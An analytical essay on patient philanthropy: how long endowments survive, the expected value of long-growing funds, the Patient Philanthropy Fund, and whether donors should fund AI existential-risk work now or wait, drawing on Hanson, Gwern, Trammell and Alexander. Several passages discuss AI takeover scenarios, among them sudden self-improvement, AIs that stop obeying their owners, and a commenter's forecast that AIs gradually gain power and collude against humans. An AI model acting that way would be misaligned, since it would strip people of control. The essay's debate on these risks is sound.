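Gwern thinks Hanson's plan would fail even if the law allowed it. In a comment on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, he cites an estimate that 99 percent of businesses and organizations die within a century. If that rate held for 12,000 years, a fund's chance of surviving would be 1 in 10^240, far too small for a gain of 10^103 to offset.

He supports this with history. The Islamic world once had tens of thousands of waqfs, charitable endowments meant to last forever, but very few survived or grew. He knows of no endowed temple or hospital of the Greco-Roman world that still exists. Wealthy institutions also become targets. The Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before the Crown seized its property, and the warlord Oda Nobunaga crushed Japanese Buddhist monasteries that had become military powers.

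An endowment can also keep its money but stop serving its founder's purpose. Gwern points out that if the founder's instructions are loose, later managers can use the money for their own causes, as conservatives say happened at the Ford Foundation. If the instructions are strict, the fund may go on doing something useless. The legal review site Jotwell reports that American courts have become more willing to change the terms of old trusts when circumstances change. This makes useless funds less likely but weakens the founder's control.

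A fund may also invest badly. The railroad magnate Wellington Burt made his heirs wait until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime, so they waited 91 years. By Gwern's account, nobody looted the estate and it paid out little, yet it shrank from about $400 million in today's money to $100 million. It lost roughly 1.5 percent a year during one of the greatest economic expansions in history.

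In reply, Trammell suggested that many of the failed institutions were never meant to be permanent, and he doubted that risk must rise with size. His best point was that the failures weren't independent. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that a conqueror seizes every endowment in a region. A single waqf then has a 0.7 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If its founder had split it into a billion tiny waqfs, the conqueror would have taken them all at once, and a historian might wrongly conclude that the chance of survival was below one in a billion.

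Gwern answered that temples, monasteries and family shrines were clearly meant to last forever, and that Islamic law didn't allow temporary waqfs. He added that the failure of a billion waqfs would still be a fact about how durable waqfs are. He seems right about the founders' intentions, but Trammell is right about the statistics, because a thousand waqfs lost in one conquest are closer to one observation than to a thousand. Gwern's examples come from several civilizations, which is enough to show that endowments rarely last a millennium. However, at a 0.5 percent annual risk of failure, a fund would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting the 1,900 years since Roman times. The lack of Roman survivors is therefore compatible with a risk well below the one Gwern assumed.

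### What risk can a fund bear?

The annual loss risk, h, is the chance in any one year that a fund is seized, wasted or turned from its purpose. If the fund otherwise earns a real return of r, its expected value, meaning the average over all outcomes weighted by their probability, changes each year by a factor of

(1 + r)(1 − h).

The fund grows in expectation as long as h is below r/(1 + r). At a return of 2 percent, the limit is 1.96 percent. The table shows the expected value of a dollar invested at 2 percent under different risks.

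| Annual loss risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 12,000 years | Expected value after 12,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 30% | about $10^103 |
| 0.058% | 94% | 1 in 1,000 | about $10^100 |
| 1% | 37% | 4 in 10^53 | about $10^51 |
| 4.5% | 1% | 1 in 10^240 | about $10^−137 |

The second row is Hanson's case. His 1 in 1,000 chance is equivalent to losing the fund about once every 1,700 years, which would make it much safer than any endowment Gwern describes. The last row uses Gwern's figure of 99 percent mortality per century.

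Gwern's figure is above the limit for a fund that earns 2 percent, but below the 4.9 percent limit for one that earns 5.2 percent, the long-run return on global shares. He would also dispute the 5.2 percent return. Like Hurford, he thinks the usual figures leave out markets that failed, such as Russia's after the revolution, and he puts the twentieth-century return nearer 2 percent. A fund spread across many countries would lose less in any one revolution, but it would still need honest trustees and a government that left it alone.

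The fund in the third row is almost certain to fail, but its expected value is enormous. A donor would choose it if they cared only about expected value, but not if they wanted to be reasonably sure of helping someone.

### Betting on the safest future

Nobody knows a fund's annual risk of being lost, and this uncertainty helps Hanson's argument. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 3 percent or 0.1 percent. The fund's chance of lasting a thousand years is almost zero at 3 percent and 37 percent at 0.1 percent, so its overall chance is the average of the two, about 18 percent. That is about a million times higher than the 1 in 6 million we would get by mistakenly averaging the risks first and using 1.55 percent for every year.

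Over long periods, the lowest plausible discount rate sets the average, because the possibilities with higher rates soon contribute little to the expected value. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* credits this result to the climate economist Martin Weitzman. Uncertainty about whether the low rate is correct reduces the expected value once, by a constant factor, whereas a yearly risk reduces it again every year. One of Gwern's critics used this to defend Hanson's figure of 1 in 1,000, reading it as the chance of a legal order so stable that a fund could grow almost undisturbed, such as a world government run by patient immortals.

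Gwern replied that it is just as easy to imagine futures in which the risk rises sharply. Those futures don't cancel the effect, because a fund can lose only what it has but can gain almost without limit. His stronger objection was that relying on this effect makes the plan a Pascalian wager, a bet that looks attractive only because the prize is vast enough to offset a tiny chance of winning. Someone who accepts every such bet would hand over his wallet to any stranger who promised a large enough reward. Many people take this as a reason to give very little weight to remote possibilities, though it is hard to set a threshold.

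Donors who accept such bets need not choose Hanson's. The commenter who defended his figure of 1 in 1,000 also pointed out other ways to gain immense influence over the future, such as making a stable legal order more likely to emerge. Spending money to prevent human extinction is another, and it would also protect every fund.

### Limits to growth

No fund could reach the largest numbers in the table. At 2 percent annual growth, a dollar would multiply by 10^80 in about 9,300 years, and that is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth in nature usually slows as it approaches some limit, and several commenters expected the economy to do the same.

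A fund that outgrows the economy reaches a limit much sooner. If it starts at a hundred-millionth of the world's yearly output, or about $1 million, and grows 2 percent a year faster than the economy, it will equal that output in about 930 years. Hanson accepts that returns would fall as such funds became a large part of all savings. Sitkoff doubts they would get that far, because he thinks a trust would have to outperform all other investments to gain a disproportionate share of wealth. That requirement is too strict, since a fund that reinvests everything can grow faster than the wealth of owners who earn the same return but spend part of it. Fees and taxes could easily remove this advantage.

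Realistically, a fund might grow for a few centuries and multiply its money hundreds or thousands of times. At a 2 percent return, money multiplies by 380 in 300 years. With a 0.5 percent risk of loss each year, the fund has a 22 percent chance of surviving that long, which reduces the expected multiple to about 85. That chance is high enough that this is no longer a Pascalian wager. Trammell's argument doesn't depend on larger growth than this. He told Bouchard that it allows for a significant risk of seizure every year and doesn't require waiting a century in particular. It does require that recipients be impatient or care too little about their descendants.

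### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give, has set up a fund like this. Its *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes a special trust within its British organization that started with $1 million and is eventually meant to become an independent charity. Trammell's research inspired the project, and he and Vivalt sit on the committee that manages it.

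The fund has about $3.25 million invested, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page. The money stays in a low-cost global index fund until the committee sees an exceptional opportunity to safeguard humanity's future, which may take years or centuries. Meanwhile, the fund makes one small grant a year to keep in practice. In September 2025 it gave $5,393, less than 0.2 percent of its present size, to METR, which measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. The fund will become independent after ten years, or when it reaches $100 million.

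The broad purpose and the committee's discretion protect the fund from becoming obsolete, but they expose it to the other half of Gwern's dilemma, because future committee members could decide that almost anything safeguards humanity. Bouchard sees no need for a special fund, because donors can invest their own money and existing foundations can redirect their spending in an emergency.

Few donors have joined so far. Giving What We Can still accepts donations through its *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page but no longer recommends the fund, because the group now relies only on charity evaluators it has investigated. Many larger foundations are considering the opposite course, which is to limit how long they exist. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today?* reports that more than a quarter of 524 foundations surveyed were actively considering this. Their main reasons included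 wanting immediate impact and fearing that future generations would ignore the donor's wishes.

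## Does the case for waiting apply to existential risk?

Founders Pledge is saving for an emergency that may be centuries away. Many effective altruists think the emergency is close and that AI will cause it. They count advanced AI among the greatest existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. Hanson thinks they have given AI too much attention too early.

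Hanson has argued about this since the 2000s, when he shared a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. His fullest statement on timing is in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by the researchers Asya Bergal and Robert Long.

Hanson expected AI to be a large part of the world eventually, and thought a few people should always be asking whether the time had come to prepare for its risks. A dozen might be enough, and he could accept a hundred. He complained that many thousands of other people who think about the future treat AI as the one serious topic. He wanted them to divide their attention among possible futures roughly by probability, with extra attention to those with extreme consequences. He suggested a book with twenty chapters on different futures, only one of them about AI.

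He also worried that early warnings about AI would make people slow to believe later warnings that were true. He saw the same problem with space colonies, because enthusiasts have said for fifty years that the time for them is now.

### The default is to wait

Hanson's reasons for waiting are the same ones he gives donors. Saved resources grow, and people who tackle a problem later know more about it. Anyone who wants to spend early therefore has to show that their cause is an exception.

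Hanson imagined asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They couldn't have done anything useful, and founding a field to study those problems would have been absurd. Engineers do plan for accidents that never happen, but they start from a concrete design. They can go through a nuclear plant pipe by pipe and ask what would happen if each one burst.

The example depends heavily on the thousand-year gap. A small group studying nuclear weapons in 1935 would have been only ten years early, and few people would now call that absurd. Hanson allowed for this by saying that people should start building a field when the time needed to build it roughly matches the time left before they need it.

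He also accepted that one scenario would justify acting early. In what he and Yudkowsky called "foom," a single AI improves so quickly that nobody can influence it once it starts. Since nobody knows when it would start, any useful work has to happen now. Hanson gave this scenario some probability, but thought Yudkowsky and others overestimated it.

### Why Hanson thought AI was not an exception

Much of the interview is about what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few big jumps. He argued that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements. The most cited papers in any academic field receive only a small share of the field's citations, and the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a jump. But he thought jumps of that size had occurred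 in computing for seventy years, and that earlier booms in AI had produced equally impressive demonstrations.

The lumpiness of AI progress affects how likely human-level AI is to arrive surprisingly early. Suppose we expect it in 200 years on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is about 0.5 percent a year, or 5 percent over the next ten years. If it depends on thousands of small steps and we are halfway there, the chance that it arrives within ten years is close to zero.

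Hanson estimated in 2012 that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries, and he defended that estimate when Long asked whether he still held it. He had reached it by asking AI researchers how far their own specialty had come in the past twenty years. Researchers who are asked directly when human-level AI will arrive tend to say 40 or 50 years, but Hanson distrusted this because their answers are inconsistent. When asked when most people would lose their jobs, they gave dates about twice as distant. He thinks people overlook obstacles when they consider a distant subject in the abstract.

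He also doubted that AI would pose many problems that people had to solve before seeing any sign of them. He expected warnings like those from car crashes, which happen one at a time and let people learn from small accidents before they face large ones.

Smooth progress makes a sudden surprise less likely, but it can still be fast or have little left to cover. A field can advance in small steps and still reach its goal in ten years. The case for waiting therefore depended most on the long timeline, and Hanson came close to admitting this. When Bergal described Christiano's work on making systems like today's safe, Hanson said he had no objection to it if human-level AI was likely within twenty years.

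### "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"

Hanson returned to the subject in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), where he also argued that losing control of an AI need not be a disaster. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army could do more damage, but owners and governments already deal with human managers and generals who stop obeying them. Rivals also limit the harm any one firm or army can do. Hanson thinks liability insurance is enough to protect bystanders from cars and planes.

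Insurance works for a plane crash because the insurer and the beneficiaries survive it. It can't compensate anyone for human extinction, so the insurance argument assumes that the worst outcome won't happen. The argument from competition is stronger, but it requires AIs to keep one another in check on our behalf.

Many people who worry about AI reject Yudkowsky's sudden scenario. Hanson ended by challenging them to explain why early work on control was still especially valuable.

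One answer came in the LessWrong discussion under *Linkpost*, from a commenter who had written a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. The commenter expected AIs to gain power gradually and then side with one another against humans, as European colonizers did against native peoples even while fighting among themselves, and thought the catastrophe would probably come in 2027 or 2028. Someone who appears to be Hanson agreed in a reply that AIs could become powerful, but doubted that they would naturally unite against humans, because humans would build them and each would start out working for somebody.

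The critic responded with a story in which European traders reach Atlantis, an island with ancient Greek technology, in 1500. The Atlanteans can buy European tools, but their own laws forbid them to understand how the tools work. They hire more and more Europeans, until by 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run the economy. The critic thought the Atlanteans would obviously have lost power long before then, even though the change was gradual and many of the Europeans had arrived as servants.

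The story assumes that the islanders can never catch up, which is one of the points in dispute. It does answer Hanson's challenge, though, by showing how a slow process can still have an early stage at which people have most of their influence. High cliffs surround the island, so in 1500 the Atlanteans could refuse to let anyone land, but by 1800 they no longer could.

In another exchange in the same discussion, a reader noted that Holden Karnofsky put the chance of no transformative AI this century at one in three, which makes it harder to argue that AI safety is more pressing than other causes. The next reply, again apparently Hanson's, was that even if AI might arrive in a few decades, there must also be something to do now that is more useful than investing the money and spending it when concrete problems appear. Someone answered that a two-thirds chance of a technology that might kill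 everyone was easily the most important thing going on.

That may be true, but it doesn't answer the point about investing. Knowing how serious a risk is helps a donor choose between AI and malaria, but not decide whether to spend money on AI this year or in ten years.

### Alexander's calculation

Delay is more dangerous when giving to reduce existential risk than when giving to relieve poverty. There will probably still be poor people to help in twenty years, but by then the chance to influence how AI develops may be gone, and the donor may not be alive.

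Alexander raised these problems after the Berkeley talk in 2013. In *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, he said he expected a singularity, a transformation of the world by technology, within about a century, and that donors might have unusual influence over it beforehand. Donors would lose the chance to give if it went badly, and nobody would need malaria nets if it went well.

He then tried to work out how likely it had to be before waiting became a mistake. He used his example of the gift to Ethiopia, but rounded its value after fifty years up to $150,000 because people would enjoy some of the benefit along the way. That is half of what investing would produce, so waiting gains another $150,000 if the world carries on. If the world ends or outgrows charity first, waiting loses whatever the early gift would have achieved by then. Alexander estimated this loss at five dates, from $15,000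 after ten years to $150,000 just before fifty, and took an average of about $60,000. Waiting breaks even when

150,000 × (1 − p) = 60,000 × p,

where p is the chance that the end comes first. That gives p = 71 percent. He had expected the calculation to favor giving now, and admitted that it had more problems than he could list.

Some of his simplifications make his case for waiting look too weak. Averaging over all fifty years, without rounding up, reduces the loss to about $43,000 and raises the break-even chance to 81 percent. He also counted the full value of Ethiopia's extra wealth even if everyone died the next day. But he ignored that money does less good as Ethiopians get richer, which favors giving now.

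The biggest problem is that the calculation is about a donor to Ethiopia, not a donor trying to reduce existential risk. It covers whether such a donor should worry about a singularity, but leaves out Alexander's own point that a donor might influence the singularity itself.

### A window that may close

A simpler test fits that donor better. The general condition for waiting compared the good a dollar does now, G₀, with the good it will do in T years, G_T, after growing at a real return of r. Now let p be the chance that the window closes before then, so that money can no longer help. This could happen because of a catastrophe, or because others have solved the problem. Waiting does more good if

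(1 − p) × (1 + r)^T × G_T > G₀.

Making the catastrophe twice as bad doubles both G_T and G₀, so the result stays the same. The seriousness of AI risk therefore can't determine whether to give now or later.

At a 5 percent annual return, money grows to 1.63 times its original value in ten years. If a dollar is as useful then as it is today, giving now is better than waiting when the chance that the opportunity closes in the meantime is above 1 − 1/1.63, or about 39 percent. Over three years the threshold is only 14 percent, because the money has less time to grow. The table gives the ten-year threshold for other returns, and for later dollars that are half or twice as useful as today's.

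| Real return | Growth in ten years | Limit if later dollars are half as useful | Limit if equally useful | Limit if twice as useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.63 times | waiting always loses | 39% | 69% |
| 10% | 2.59 times | 23% | 61% | 81% |
| 20% | 6.19 times | 68% | 84% | 92% |

Better knowledge could easily make a later dollar twice as useful, since a donor who understands the problem can avoid research that leads nowhere. But later dollars could be less useful if other donors have already paid for the best projects or too little time remains to start new ones.

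A boom in AI shares seems to favor waiting, but less than the table suggests, because the shares would do best in the futures where the window closes soonest. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, the shares grow 6-fold in ten years, but there is a 90 percent chance that the window has closed. With slow progress, they grow only 1.2-fold and the window stays open. The average growth is 3.6-fold and the average chance that the window is open is 55 percent, so multiplying the two suggests that waiting doubles the good done. In fact the expected amount of useful money is

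0.5 × 0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 × 1.2 = 0.9

for each dollar invested, and waiting loses.

A donor who watches events can do better than this by selling the shares and spending the money as soon as progress speeds up. Whether this works depends on Hanson's claim about visible warnings, and on how early the warnings come. With years of warning, a donor can keep the money invested and still act in time, but with only months, the money may arrive before there are any researchers to fund, because training them takes years.

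Early work can also make later work better. Suppose donors will spend $1 billion on AI safety ten years from now. If $10 million of research today makes that spending 2 percent more productive, it is worth $20 million at that point. Invested at 5 percent, the $10 million would have grown to only $16.3 million. This resembles the argument for recruiting donors early and has the same limit, because while the first researchers in a field may shape everything that follows, the thousandth probably won't.

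### Hanson's timeline in 2026

The estimate of at least a century now looks badly wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AIs completing very large software engineering tasks whose results are easy to check. Its author expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because more useful AIs speed up AI research. During 2025, many forecasters pushed back their dates for human-level AI, but according to FutureSearch, everyone in its comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

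Hanson told Bergal and Long that it might be time to set up a tracking system, so people would know when to start building the field. He also wanted those who expected AI soon to produce concrete models. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) does something like this by estimating how much more computing power and how much better methods AI needs to automate coding, based on how much AI already speeds up research and how much revenue it earns.

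Easily checked software is a favorable case for AI, and Hanson always stressed the many small, messy tasks that people overlook. Even so, twenty years is no longer a short timeline for anyone who takes these forecasts seriously. Hanson should have little objection to spending on AI safety now, by the standard he gave in 2019.

However, human-level AI may not close the window when it arrives. If there is a 60 percent chance that it arrives within ten years, and money would still be useful afterwards in half of those cases, the chance that the window closes is 30 percent. That is below the 39 percent limit, so a donor earning 5 percent could still do slightly more good by waiting.

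In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson reviewed a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we can't predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful, and that it will therefore probably kill us. Hanson doubts that all influence on AI must come early. He thinks there might be a long period in which people can watch what AIs do and reward the behavior they like.

His main objection was that the argument proves too much. Our human descendants will also change through selection and training, so the same reasoning would imply that they will kill anyone weaker and lead joyless lives. A commenter replied that good things survive change when people who value them guide it. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, the commenter wrote, but an engineer can still improve one safely.

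Vasco Grilo, who shared Hanson's review on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. Such a bet has an advantage for a patient donor because, unlike AI shares, it pays off when progress is slow and there is still time to use the money.

### What funders are doing

Some funders are already giving quickly to work on existential risk. The newsletter *AI #134* reported in September 2025 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, had distributed $34 million in grants. That is about ten times the total the Patient Philanthropy Fund has invested.

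In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), MacAskill urged effective altruists to broaden their work and help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people do. He thinks people who move into neglected topics, such as the rights of AIs or the danger that a small group will use AI to seize power, generally do more good than additional people in technical AI safety.

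This is a case for early spending on those topics in particular, because the first few researchers can define the problems for everyone who comes later, as in the $10 million example. The case is weaker for the next grant to an established research program. A funder of such a program might reasonably hold some money back, because AIs that get better at research could let each dollar buy more of it in two years. The same improvement would leave less time to use the results, so the funder would need to plan how to spend the reserve quickly.

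### What Hanson would rather people worried about

Timing explains only part of Hanson's disagreement with effective altruists. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), he asked why we should worry more about being replaced by AI descendants than by human descendants with strange values. He thinks the answer is mostly partiality toward our own kind, and accuses the worriers of "othering" AIs, or fearing them for being different. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* grants that he has noticed a real tension, since AI risk is about fearing something we don't control, but asks whether such fear is always a vice. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* wrote that Hanson doesn't want the future to go well by present human values. Someone with that view will see less to lose if AIs take over, whenever it happens.

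Hanson now focuses on the danger of cultural drift, his term for societies' values changing in harmful ways with nothing to correct them. Most of the twelve posts he published between mid-September and late October 2026 were about culture and morality, and only one had AI in its title.

He explained the idea in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. In 1700, he said, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures living close to starvation. If one adopted a harmful custom, it tended to die out and its neighbors took over. Since then, nations have absorbed the villages, and the world's elites now share a similar culture. Values change faster, and there are fewer alternatives to compare them with and weaker penalties for mistakes. Falling birth rates, which he blames on cultural trends, led Hanson to this idea. He argues that innovation will slow to a stop if population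 declines.

In *The End of Culture*, Hanson says he thinks a solution would require learning to manage cultures, adopting better systems of government, and getting people to value their culture's long-term survival, which he admits is a lot to ask. One participant in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubted that the threat was severe, because much can happen in fifty to a hundred years and religious groups that now have many children may become more liberal.

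In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson became a little more hopeful about cultural drift, provided that human-level AI arrives before our civilization falls. He thinks AI could stop the drift because people may let market competition shape the culture of AIs more freely than they let it shape their own. Laws that force AIs to follow human values would prevent this. Hanson may therefore think that some AI safety spending would do harm whenever the money is spent.

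Hanson chooses subjects that are important, neglected and possible to make progress on. Cultural drift may well qualify, but his 2019 argument for waiting seems to apply to it more strongly than to AI, since the harm would unfold over generations and nobody has designed a concrete remedy. He could answer that falling birth rates are already a visible warning. He could also point out that much of investors' return depends on innovation. If innovation does stop, a donor's money may hardly grow while they wait for a better time to fight cultural drift.
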